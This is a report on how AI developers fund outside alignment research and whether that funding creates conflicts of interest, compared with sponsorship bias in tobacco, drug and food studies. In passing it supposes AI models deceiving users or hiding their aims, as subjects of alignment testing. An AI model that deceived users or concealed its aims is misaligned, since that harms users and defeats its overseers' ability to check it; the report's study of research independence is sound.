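# Developer Funding, Conflicts of Interest and the Independence of Alignment Research

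## How developers pay for outside alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to test whether they do. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers misuse, such as using a chatbot to help with a cyberattack. One standard alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they rated highly. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants*, a 2023 call for grant applications, explains that this method may fail when a model is far more capable than its raters. If such a model writes a million lines of complicated code, the raters cannot reliably tell whether the code is safe to run, so their ratings no longer steer the model towards safe code. Some alignment researchers look for ways to let AI systems help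 people check other AI systems. Others try to work out what a model is doing from its internal calculations, or build tests for dangerous abilities and dishonesty.

Developers, the companies that build the most advanced ("frontier") models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, do much of the alignment research with their own staff. Universities, nonprofits and government institutes also do alignment research. Some of their funding is philanthropic. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered grants for technical safety research in its 2025 *Request for Proposals*. Governments also fund this work, and under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) itself decides which alignment projects get money. Developers also pay outsiders to study how to make the developers' own products safe.

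Developers have given reasons for funding outside research. When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it argued that the problems ahead need "a broader pool of researchers", and that many capable engineers want to move into safety work but don't know how. Four developers had also promised to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems, as part of voluntary commitments they signed at the White House in 2023. The same four companies founded the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit. Its *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* (2023) presented a new pool of research money as an important part of keeping that promise.

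Developer funding raises concern because the company paying for the research also stands to gain or lose from the results. If testing shows that a model deceives its users or helps with a biological weapon, the finding can delay a release, put off customers or give a regulator grounds to act.

### The programmes and their terms

Three programmes matter most here. The AI Safety Fund pools money from several developers and philanthropists and makes grants to organisations. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship and the Anthropic Fellows Program pay individuals to do research for a few months, guided by company staff. The fund set out its terms in two 2024 requests for proposals, one on cybersecurity and one on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). OpenAI (2026) and Anthropic published theirs in calls for applicants.

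| | AI Safety Fund | OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Anthropic Fellows Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $350,000 to $600,000 per project in biosecurity and cybersecurity; up to $500,000 for work on agents | Monthly stipend and computing support | $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing |
| Who selects | At first the Meridian Institute; the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund since 2025 | OpenAI | Anthropic, with the nonprofit Constellation running applications and interviews |
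| Who mentors | Nobody; grantees run their own projects | OpenAI staff | Anthropic staff |
| What fellows or grantees must produce | Results within a year, open to all unless openness would do harm | A substantial output, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset | A public output, such as a paper |
| Access | Research on deployed models only | Credits for OpenAI's models, no access to internal systems | Mostly open models and public interfaces |

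The AI Safety Fund, the oldest of the three, began in October 2023 with over $10 million from four companies (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), two foundations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation) and two individuals (former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn). The Frontier Model Forum announced only the combined total, so the companies' share is unclear.

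The funders had the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, distribute the money, with advice from a committee of independent experts, experts from AI companies and people with grantmaking experience. Company staff therefore had an advisory role from the start. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* (2024) describes a first round in which the fund approached researchers directly. In the open competitions that followed at the end of 2024, the fund told applicants that it was "independent of its funders" and that critical views of those funders would not rule out a grant. Applicants also had to satisfy a conflict-of-interest policy. These were only written commitments, but they were backed by an administrator that was not itself an AI company.

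That arrangement lasted less than two years. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began to manage the fund directly. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, member companies' fees pay for the Forum, and their representatives make up its board. The companies' contribution to the fund hadn't changed, but a body that they jointly pay for and oversee now ran it. In an archived notice about the handover, the AI Safety Fund praised the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" and its ability to match research spending to emerging priorities. People inside the companies see problems in new models months before anyone else does, and a grantmaker who hears about them early can spend better, though a sceptic would object to the same closeness.

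It is hard to tell whether the handover changed who got money. In December 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients of more than $5 million, an average of over $450,000 each, chosen from more than 100 proposals. They included Caltech, the University of Toronto, Morgan State University and the research organisations FAR.AI and Apollo Research, and their subjects ranged from biosecurity to the oversight of AI agents. They had applied to calls that Meridian issued, with deadlines in January 2025, long before the Forum took charge. The Forum credited "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers, so it is unclear from the announcement who made the final choice. The next grants will be a clearer test. According to *AI Safety Fund*, the Forum's overview of the scheme, the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on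 urgent obstacles in safety and security research. Whoever decides which obstacles are urgent will have a good deal of influence over what researchers propose.

Anthropic planned the pilot of its Fellows Program for 10 to 15 people, who would work full-time with its researchers for six months from March 2025 without becoming employees. The fellowships now last four months, and Anthropic counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* puts the stipend at a little over $65,000 for the four months. Computing adds about $60,000 per fellow. If every fellow so far had received those terms, the total would be roughly $25 million, more than twice the founding money of the AI Safety Fund. This estimate is rough because the pilot ran for a different length of time, but it suggests that one company's fellowship may well be a bigger channel for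 developer money than the fund that four companies share.

Many fellows go on to work for Anthropic, the developer that paid for their research. In its call for the May and July 2026 cohorts, the company reported that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received a full-time job offer. Its latest figures, from a later call, are that over 65% published work and over 35% joined the company. The lower figures don't necessarily show a decline, since some papers go unpublished and some people turn down job offers. Built In puts the share of fellows who received offers at 25 to 50% across earlier cohorts.

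Anthropic's call for fellows openly seeks people who "would be interested in a full-time role at Anthropic", and describes Constellation as its recruiting partner. The programme has also grown beyond safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today* (2026), a university careers notice, reports that by September 2026 the programme had five tracks, including reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems. Developers need both skills to build any model, so an "Anthropic fellow" may be doing no safety research.

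OpenAI's fellowship has no track record yet, since its first cohort began on September 14, 2026 and finishes on February 5, 2027. OpenAI did not state the stipend amount in its announcement. Fellows can work from Constellation's offices in Berkeley, which also host Anthropic's fellows. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research.

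OpenAI announced the programme hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two of its own safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). The timing proves little about motive, because designing a five-month fellowship and finding a host for it takes longer than a few hours. The article also describes the fellows as working on safety "at arm's length from the company". They cannot use OpenAI's internal systems, but their mentors work for OpenAI, so the description fits their access much better than their guidance.

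OpenAI had paid outside researchers before, through its Superalignment Fast Grants of 2023, which offered $10 million in partnership with Eric Schmidt. Academic labs, nonprofits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half for living costs and half for computing and research. OpenAI listed the topics it most wanted to fund and promised a reply within four weeks of the deadline. A commenter on *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the share from Schmidt's organisation at half or more. OpenAI's announcement gives no split. If the comment is right, OpenAI was choosing how to spend what was largely a philanthropist's money. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team behind the grants, after its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike had left. Leike is now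 one of the mentors for Anthropic's fellows.

### What a conflict of interest is

The usual definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where people have argued about company money for much longer than in AI. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* (National Academies, 2009), by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, splits the idea into three parts. The primary interest is the purpose a professional's judgement ought to serve, such as sound research. The secondary interest is something else the professional stands to gain, such as income. The conflict is a situation in which the secondary interest could have too much influence on judgements about the primary one.

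On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not anything goes wrong. A football referee whose daughter plays for one of the teams has a conflict of interest even if every call is fair. The committee stressed that pointing out a conflict describes the person's situation and implies nothing about their character. The secondary interest isn't shameful either, because researchers need an income and a fellowship is a respectable way to get one. The committee concentrated on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than ambition or friendship, and denied that money is necessarily more corrupting.

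The committee also considered two replies that researchers tend to make. The first is that they would never let a funder sway them. The committee answered that outsiders usually cannot determine someone's motives, and that a serious attempt would be intrusive and slow. The second is that critics should judge the results and ignore the funding. The committee answered that most people who rely on research cannot check it, and that those who can may do so too late to prevent harm. This second reply is probably stronger in alignment research than in medicine, because another team can often rerun an experiment on an openly available model in days, whereas repeating a drug trial can take years. But rerunning an experiment doesn't show which other experiments the researchers might have done with different funding.

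A conflict of interest differs from both misconduct and bias. Misconduct is something a person does, such as inventing data or hiding results that a contract obliged them to report. Bias here means a systematic error that pushes findings in one direction. A fellow funded by OpenAI who publishes a careful and damaging study of an OpenAI model has a conflict of interest but has not produced a biased result. A professor with no ties to any company may still publish a biased result after testing models with a badly made questionnaire. Conflicts of interest and bias would be linked if sponsored studies, taken together, favoured their sponsors more than other studies do, a pattern called sponsorship bias. A single paper can hardly reveal this pattern, because any one favourable result may be correct.

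Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, argue for a narrower concept of conflict of interest that doesn't include every interest a person has. Some people object that funding deserves no special attention because everyone has interests. A Scottish judge took roughly this view in 2005, in a smoker's case against Imperial Tobacco that Bero and Grundy use to make their argument. He found the company's well-paid experts less biased than unpaid ones who had given their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict of interest. It must be possible, at least in theory, to remove it, as when someone sells their shares, so a person's education doesn't count. Within a given set of circumstances, it pushes judgement in a consistent direction. Its influence can also spread far beyond one person, because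 a sponsor can fund many people at once.

By these rules, a researcher's conviction that advanced AI is dangerous is an interest but not a conflict of interest. It may well influence the work, but other researchers hold the opposite conviction. A grant from a developer is a conflict. The hope of a job is harder to classify. Bero and Grundy list career advancement among ordinary interests, while the National Academies count the desire for professional advancement as a secondary interest that can create a conflict. Their disagreement matters less when a researcher hopes for a job at one particular company, because that hope favours the same company every time and the researcher could give it up by ruling out working there. Such a hope looks much more like a conflict of interest than like general ambition.

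### Five ways to be independent

An alignment study can be independent of a developer in some respects and not in others, so it is useful to ask separately about money, the choice of question, access to models, publication and later employment.

Research can be independent of the developer it concerns in five ways, each a matter of degree. It is independent in money when the developer cannot cut off or refuse to renew its funding because of what it finds. It is independent in its question when someone other than the developer decides what to study. It is independent in access when the researchers can run their experiments without the developer's permission, and in publication when the developer cannot delay, alter or block a paper. Independence in later employment is the hardest to determine because it depends on what researchers expect. They have it to the extent that they do not need the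 developer's good opinion to get their next job.

The Anthropic Fellows Program's independence from Anthropic varies across these measures. Anthropic provides the money. Anthropic and the fellows share the choice of question, since its mentors pitch ideas that fit the company's research priorities and the fellows choose among them and shape the project with their mentor. The fellows' access is largely independent of Anthropic because they work mainly with open models, which anyone can download and run, and with interfaces that any member of the public can pay to use. A critic with enough computing power could repeat much of their work without asking Anthropic for anything. Their independence in publication is less clear, because Anthropic sets a public output as the goal in its call for applicants but doesn't specify who has final approval of a draft. Fellows depend heavily on Anthropic for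 later employment, since the company hires many of them.

So a fellow can run an experiment that Anthropic has no power to stop, on a question that Anthropic's staff suggested, while hoping for a job at Anthropic. Neither "independent" nor "captured" describes such work well. Applicants for AI Safety Fund grants, by contrast, write their own proposals within topics that the fund sets, and no company mentor supervises them. But they may study only models that developers have already deployed, not models still in training.

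Researchers can be financially independent of developers without being independent of them in other ways. MATS, an educational nonprofit, pays its research fellows $5,000 a month and gives them a computing budget of $8,000 a month. Its mentors for autumn 2026 include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. A fellow may receive nothing from a developer and still spend ten weeks on a question that a developer's employee thought worth studying.

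Two questions recur in the rest of this report: whether developer funding distorts the results of alignment research or its choice of subjects, and whether money from other sources has a value that developers' money lacks. Answering the first does not settle the second. Developers might fund honest work but neglect important questions, in which case a donor could do a great deal of good by funding research on them. Or developers' money might distort the research while a donor's money does little to help, because it pays for projects a developer would otherwise have funded or because the donor has similar interests.

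## What sponsorship did to results in tobacco, drug and food research

### Tobacco

The best evidence on sponsorship bias comes from industries that have funded research for decades, most notoriously tobacco. By the early 1950s, medical journals had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. In 1954, the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies and public relations executive John W. Hill set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill persuaded the companies' heads that paying for science would serve them better than avoiding it, because grants could give more prominence to scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease and so prolong the controversy. The committee hired its associate scientific director, Robert Hockett,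 from a foundation that the sugar industry had created in 1943 to fund research supporting its position, where he had been the first scientific director, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

Whistleblowers and lawsuits later exposed the companies' internal documents. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the companies had known that smoking and secondhand smoke were dangerous and that nicotine was addictive, and had spent large sums on research that claimed tobacco does not cause cancer. Company lawyers helped to manage the scientific work, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute*. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major UK tobacco company, that shows the industry knew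 its voluntary marketing codes did not work. It promoted them anyway, to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments. A 1998 legal settlement forced the companies to dissolve the Council and two other research bodies, and in 2006 a US judge, Gladys Kessler, barred the companies from rebuilding these bodies under another name.

Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, examined 106 review articles, published between 1980 and 1995, on whether passive smoking harms health. Such reviews draw on much the same evidence, so different conclusions need some other explanation. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 31 of the reviews, and 29 of those concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero also considered each article's quality, topic, year and peer review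 status, but only the authors' affiliation predicted the conclusion.

The BMJ news item *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reported that authors with industry ties were 88 times more likely to find passive smoking harmless. That figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if people read it as a ratio of probabilities. The odds were 29 to 2 for the affiliated authors and 10 to 65 for the others, which gives a ratio of about 94, or 88 after adjustment for other factors. The corresponding proportions are 94% and 13%, still a sevenfold difference.

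Very few of the reviewers searched for studies systematically, so most could choose which evidence to discuss. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who paid for them. It is unclear from these numbers whether industry money changed anyone's mind or went to people who already doubted the danger (a form of industrial selection).

### Drugs and medical devices

Tobacco is an extreme case because the companies were defending a product that kills many of its users. Most drug companies sell products that help people, and regulators check their trials, so medicine is a fairer test of how sponsorship normally affects research.

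The fullest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It covers 75 papers, each of which compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with studies that had other funding, so it draws on far more than 75 individual studies. Lundh's team pooled results from papers that had measured the same thing.

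| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio (sponsored against other studies) | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on whether the product works favour it | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
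| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio is one proportion divided by another. If 50 of 100 independent studies favour a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 means that about 63 of 100 sponsored studies do, with a confidence interval of about 58 to 68. About 13 of those 63 favourable studies, or one in five, are therefore in excess of the independent rate. That gap is far smaller than the one in the passive smoking reviews, but large enough to matter to a doctor choosing between two drugs.

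The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often. If the two agree in 90 of 100 independent studies, a ratio of 0.83 means they agree in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. Some of the bias therefore enters when authors describe their findings.

The evidence on harms is much weaker. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2018), the journal version of the review, reports "no difference" between sponsored and other studies. But the confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report reassuring results on harms a third less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often. The four papers behind the estimate cannot settle the question. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as very low for harms, moderate for whether products work and low for the studies' conclusions.

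Sloppy methods do not explain the gap. Reviewers of medical trials use checklists for risk of bias to check, for example, whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, and whether the researchers kept track of patients who dropped out. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on these points and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and staff from knowing who is getting which treatment.

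These checks mostly assess whether a trial was a fair test of its own question. A company can still choose a question that suits it and run a flawless trial, and trials that were never published can't be detected by checking only published ones. Lisa Bero, a co-author of the review, complained in Medical Xpress (2017) that no standard tool counted industry sponsorship itself as a risk of bias.

### How a well-run trial can favour its sponsor

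The result of a drug trial depends heavily on what the new drug is compared with. A sponsor can test it against a placebo, a weak rival, or a rival given at a dose that puts it at a disadvantage. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, with another statin or a different drug. It cites an earlier review of 42 trials of competing statins, almost all of which compared doses that were not equivalent.

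In 189 of the 192 trials, the researchers measured only stand-ins for health, such as cholesterol levels, and not heart attacks, strokes or deaths. A drug can look good on a stand-in without helping patients more. But nearly all the trials shared this weakness, so it cannot explain much of the difference between sponsors.

Trial designers also decide which patients to enrol. In 1996, an unsponsored analysis found that the herbal remedy St John's wort worked better than a placebo for mild to moderately severe depression. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, later backed a trial that found the herb ineffective for major depression. Critics replied that the trial's patients were seriously depressed, and that even the herb's strongest advocates did not claim it helped such people. Both findings could be correct, but Pfizer's was more useful for selling Zoloft.

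After a trial ends, its sponsor can influence whether the results are published. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* (Fugh-Berman, 2013) cites an analysis of 546 registered drug trials. Within two years of the trials' completion, researchers had published about a third of the industry-funded trials and more than half of the government-funded ones.

Finally, authors can present an unfavourable result as favourable. GlaxoSmithKline, which agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion to settle a range of US government allegations, had hired contractors to ghostwrite articles about its antidepressant Paxil. The articles claimed that the drug was safe and effective for depressed adolescents, although the study they cited had failed to show a benefit on either its main or its secondary measures.

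The statin trials are especially informative because companies were competing with each other. Bero and colleagues found no significant difference overall between industry-funded trials and the rest, but results did differ by which company had paid. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favouring the newer drug or the statin under test were about 20 times higher if its maker was the sponsor. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 4 to 93, but the direction is clear. Similarly, *Impact of Industry Sponsorship on Research Outcomes*, a summary of an earlier version of the Cochrane review, gives a risk ratio of 5.90 for favourable conclusions when the treatment's own maker paid rather than its rival's. Comparing only "industry" with "non-industry" studies can hide this effect, because companies on opposite sides of a comparison push the results in opposite directions.

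Laboratory research is less regulated than trials on patients, and the gap between industry-funded and independent results can be wider there. Fugh-Berman describes a dispute over whether anaemia drugs given to cancer patients might help tumours grow. In 32 of 34 studies, researchers without industry funding found that the drugs set off signals in cells that could promote cancer. None of the ten researchers whom the manufacturers funded or employed reported such signals. The numbers are small, and whether the drugs make tumours grow in people was still an open question in 2013, but the gap between 94% and zero is far larger than any in the pooled trial data.

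### Soft drinks and the most cited trials

Sponsorship seems to matter in food research as well, though the evidence is thinner. Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero (2016), in *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, examined 31 reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect people's weight. Companies that make or use artificial sweeteners, or their trade bodies, funded only four. Three of those four reported results favourable to the drinks, compared with one of the 23 reviews that had no known industry funding. The risk ratio is 17, but with so few reviews the confidence interval runs from about 2 to 127.

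The conclusions differed less. All four sweetener-funded reviews reached favourable conclusions, but so did 15 of the 23 reviews funded by neither the sweetener industry nor its rivals. This is partly because Mandrioli and colleagues counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable, since it doesn't find the drinks harmful. They also could not agree on how to classify the results of 12 of the 31 reviews. The comparison with rival industries is more telling, because all four reviews funded by sugar and water companies concluded that artificially sweetened drinks were bad for people's weight.

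Authors' own ties to food companies also mattered, whoever paid for the review. Of the 22 reviews with at least one author who had such ties, 18 had favourable conclusions, compared with one of the other nine. Five reviews had favourable conclusions despite unfavourable results, and all five had at least one author with ties to the food industry.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) covers the 600 most cited trials of those years. Companies paid for at least part of 409 of them, and 89% of those 409 reached conclusions that favoured the sponsor's product. The share was 92% when companies were the only funders and 80% when they shared the cost with other funders.

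The 89% success rate is weak evidence of bias. Siena and colleagues give no matching figure for trials without industry money, and they accept that their results do not necessarily prove bias. Researchers probably also cite trials of successful treatments more than trials of unsuccessful ones, so a list of the most cited trials would contain many successes even without sponsor influence. The gap between 92% and 80% is better evidence, though companies may prefer to fully fund trials that they expect to succeed.

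### Whether sponsors simply back winners

This last possibility could explain much of the evidence so far. A company that has spent years developing a drug knows a lot about it before paying for a large trial. If companies mostly test drugs that are likely to work, their trials will produce favorable results even if everyone involved is fair. Independent researchers may test less promising treatments and so report more failures.

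Different funders often pay for trials that compare the same two drugs, and *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares the results of such trials. When Wyeth launched the antidepressant Effexor, it paid for trials against Prozac, Eli Lilly's best-selling drug. Effexor did better in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Because every trial compared the same drugs, Wyeth's skill at picking promising drugs cannot explain the difference.

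Oostrom repeated this comparison across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. The objection was partly right. Companies did test more effective drugs, and they also tested them against weaker rivals. Both choices inflate a simple comparison between sponsored and independent trials. But when Oostrom compared only trials of the same pair of drugs, a drug still looked 49% more effective if its manufacturer was a sponsor. This was a gain of 0.17 standard deviations, compared with the average drug's advantage of 0.35 over the placebo or the weakest drug in its trial. The difference can be large. In sponsored trials of paroxetine against a placebo, 47% of patients on paroxetine improved substantially, compared with 31% on the placebo. In the other trials, the figures were 25% and 23%.

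Most of the gap seems to come from unpublished trials. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug had done well, while for other trials the result made little difference. Oostrom found 77 unpublished trials, and including them shrank the gap by a fifth. Many more probably remain hidden. Oostrom's rough estimates suggest that publishing every trial would remove between half and nine tenths of the gap, depending on how many hidden trials there are and what they found. Differences in dose, trial length, trial size and type of patient explained only about 4% of the gap, though that estimate is very uncertain and Oostrom could not measure every aspect of design.

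The timing fits this explanation. In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers had not registered in advance, which made it harder to hide failed trials. The sponsorship effect was about 0.22 standard deviations before the change and about 0.07 afterwards. Other rules and habits were changing in the same years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

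Better methods should usually make a drug look less impressive, which weakens another defence of sponsored trials, that their results are more favourable because companies run them better. Companies often do have more money and experience, and among the most cited trials, those with only industry funding shared their full protocols more often than the rest. But among the statin trials, properly blinded trials were less likely to favour the test drug. Large trials are a partial exception, because they can detect small benefits that a small trial would miss, but Oostrom found no significant difference in size between sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs.

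All of this evidence is observational, since nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random. Some studies with undisclosed funding may have had company money, which would blur the comparison. Oostrom's result comes from psychiatry, where doctors score improvement by judgement, and it is small and statistically uncertain when antipsychotics are analysed separately. The research also depends a good deal on one person, Bero, who co-wrote the passive smoking, Cochrane, statin and sweetener studies. Oostrom's work is valuable partly because it reaches a similar conclusion independently and by a different method.

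Some studies find no clear effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of probiotics and similar ingredients in infant formula, and reports no significant link between funding and conclusions. Conclusions were positive in 80% of the industry trials and 64% of the trials with declared non-industry funding, a ratio of 1.26, almost identical to Cochrane's ratio for favourable results. But only 11 trials had declared non-industry funding, too few to distinguish such a gap from chance.

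The objection about winners therefore weakens the case for sponsorship bias in drug research but does not defeat it. As a group, sponsored studies make products look better than independent studies of the same products do, and the bias favors whoever paid. Readers have good reason to discount sponsored results somewhat, although if Oostrom is right about publication, most of the individual trials could be honest.

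### How far the comparison with alignment research holds

Developers have a stake in what alignment researchers find, and those researchers have plenty of room for judgement. Someone testing whether a chatbot deceives its users has to choose the prompts, the version of the model, the number of attempts and what counts as deception. Each choice can be defensible and still lower the measured rate of deception. Researchers probably have more freedom here than in antidepressant trials, most of which use the same rating scale for depression. In this respect, alignment research looks more like the laboratory studies of anaemia drugs than a large clinical trial.

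Unpublished results could be a bigger problem in alignment research than in medicine. A late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average, so a company cannot run it thirty times and publish the best one. An alignment researcher can try many versions of an experiment in a week and write up the clearest, usually without registering a plan first. Academics with no company money can do this too, so it is sponsorship bias only if the unpublished results tend to be the ones the sponsor would dislike.

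Medical research offers the least guidance on the alignment research where bias would be most dangerous, such as tests for deception or for help with biological weapons. These tests resemble studies of a drug's harms more than studies of its benefits, and Cochrane had only four papers to pool on how sponsorship affects findings about harms.

It also matters whether the companies that pay have the same interests. Statin makers wanted opposite results, so their trials contradicted one another and attentive readers could see that something was wrong. The tobacco companies wanted the same result and paid for research through a joint committee. The developers behind the AI Safety Fund compete over whose model is safest, but they might all welcome evidence that frontier models in general are manageable. Their fund has said in writing that critics are welcome to apply, and there is no sign that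 they created it for the tobacco committee's purpose. Still, readers can't rely on rivalry between companies to correct a bias that would suit all of them.

The comparison with drug trials fails in one important way, because in alignment research it can be hard to say which result would favour the funder. A drug trial tests a product that the sponsor sells, so everyone knows which result the sponsor wants. Many alignment projects test a training method, or a technique for working out what a model is doing internally, often on an open model from another organisation. A paper showing that models can hide their aims might embarrass the developer that paid for it, or might support that developer's argument that safety work like its own is essential. Anyone calculating a risk ratio like Cochrane's for alignment research would first have to decide which findings favour the funder, and reasonable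 people would disagree.

Developers also need their systems to work. If a developer adopts a faulty safety method because of a flattering study, the fault ends up in its own product. Developers therefore have a reason to want accurate research that tobacco companies lacked, since tobacco sales depended on doubt about the product. Drug companies need working products too, but a sponsorship effect still appeared in their research, because a drug can sell well while being somewhat less effective than the published trials suggest. A developer's need for accurate research is probably strongest when a fault would quickly annoy its customers. It is weaker when a fault is rare, slow to appear or mainly harmful to people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack. It may be weakest just before a release, when the developer has already paid to train the model and a bad test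 result would delay it.

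## How a funder can shape a field by choosing whom to pay

A company can change what researchers in a field believe without interfering in their work, because its money affects who can do a lot of research. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, call this industrial selection. A funder looks for researchers whose methods or topics already suit it and pays them to do more of the same. Nobody alters a result, and the researchers can truthfully say they held their views before they were funded.

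Industrial selection may be one reason why arguments about company funding are so rarely resolved. Critics point to a skewed body of research, and industry scientists take this as an attack on their honesty. Holman and Bruner quote three scientists who call such suspicion "completely irrational", on the grounds that people in companies and universities trained in the same laboratories under the same mentors. Both sides could be right, because selection can bias a field even if everyone in it is honest.

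### The heart-rhythm drugs

Holman and Bruner based their argument on a medical disaster. Because an irregular heartbeat often precedes a heart attack, many doctors assumed that suppressing irregular beats with drugs would prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown, the Harvard professor who proposed the idea in 1979, warned that the drugs sometimes made the problem worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. His group gave the drugs only to high-risk patients and judged the treatment by whether patients died.

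Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it made the heartbeat more regular. That takes days or weeks to establish, while counting deaths takes years and costs far more.

Drug companies chose to work with researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. Manufacturers organised a conference on how the US regulator should evaluate the drugs and arranged for Morganroth to chair it. One speaker argued that measuring deaths would be unreasonably expensive. Researchers who disagreed attended, but none gave a talk on how to measure whether the drugs worked. Over the next few years the quick test became standard, even among researchers who received no company money. Morganroth recommended the same method before and after working with the companies, so the funding doesn't seem to have changed his mind.

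Eventually a large trial counted deaths. It randomly assigned about 1,500 heart attack survivors to a placebo or to one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide, according to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The drugs could suppress irregular heartbeats in all of these patients, so by the quick test the treatment worked. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* reports that after ten months 7.7% of the patients on the drugs had died, against 3% of those on the placebo. Doctors had prescribed such drugs widely, and Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that puts the resulting deaths in the tens or even hundreds of thousands.

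Winkle's story fits the idea of industrial selection less neatly. When he began to suspect that the drugs had deadly side effects and tested them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts because of what he had found. They didn't ask him to change a finding, but other researchers could see what had happened. Any who then chose projects less likely to lose funding were responding to ordinary pressure from the funder, which isn't selection. The real episode probably involved both pressure and selection.

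### How the model works

Holman and Bruner used a computer simulation to find out whether selection would be enough without any pressure. They adapted a model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in which 20 researchers choose between two actions. Here the choice is whether to give patients a heart-rhythm drug or leave them untreated. Patients do well 50% of the time without the drug and 45% of the time with it, so the researchers ought to conclude that it does harm. The simulation then runs in rounds:

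1. Each researcher takes whichever action they currently think is better, and counts the successes. Some researchers are more productive than others, and start with anything from 50 to 100 trials a round.
2. The researchers revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They use their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.
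3. The company looks for researchers whose methods make the drug succeed more than 48% of the time. It pays each of them to run extra trials, 20 a round in one version and 100 in another.
4. In each round there is a 2% chance that one researcher leaves. A newcomer takes the vacant place and copies the method of someone already in the field, usually someone productive.

The researchers' methods differ because two people can give the same drug and count success differently, so one might see it work 42% of the time and another 52%. The simulation draws each researcher's success rates at random from a bell curve around the true rates, and a wider curve means a more diverse field. The company's threshold is low, since a drug that works 48% of the time is still worse than no treatment.

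A newcomer's chance of copying a particular researcher is that researcher's number of trials divided by the total for everyone the newcomer could copy. So a researcher who runs 75 trials without company money and 100 more with it is more than twice as likely to pass on a method as a colleague who runs only 75. The money immediately produces more data of the kind the company likes, and it also gradually changes which methods the field uses.

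Even without company funding, the simulated researchers reached the right answer less often when their methods varied more, because some methods wrongly favoured the drug. Company funding made this worse, and paying for 100 extra trials did more harm than paying for 20. When all the researchers used the same method, the funding had no effect because the company had no reason to prefer one researcher over another.

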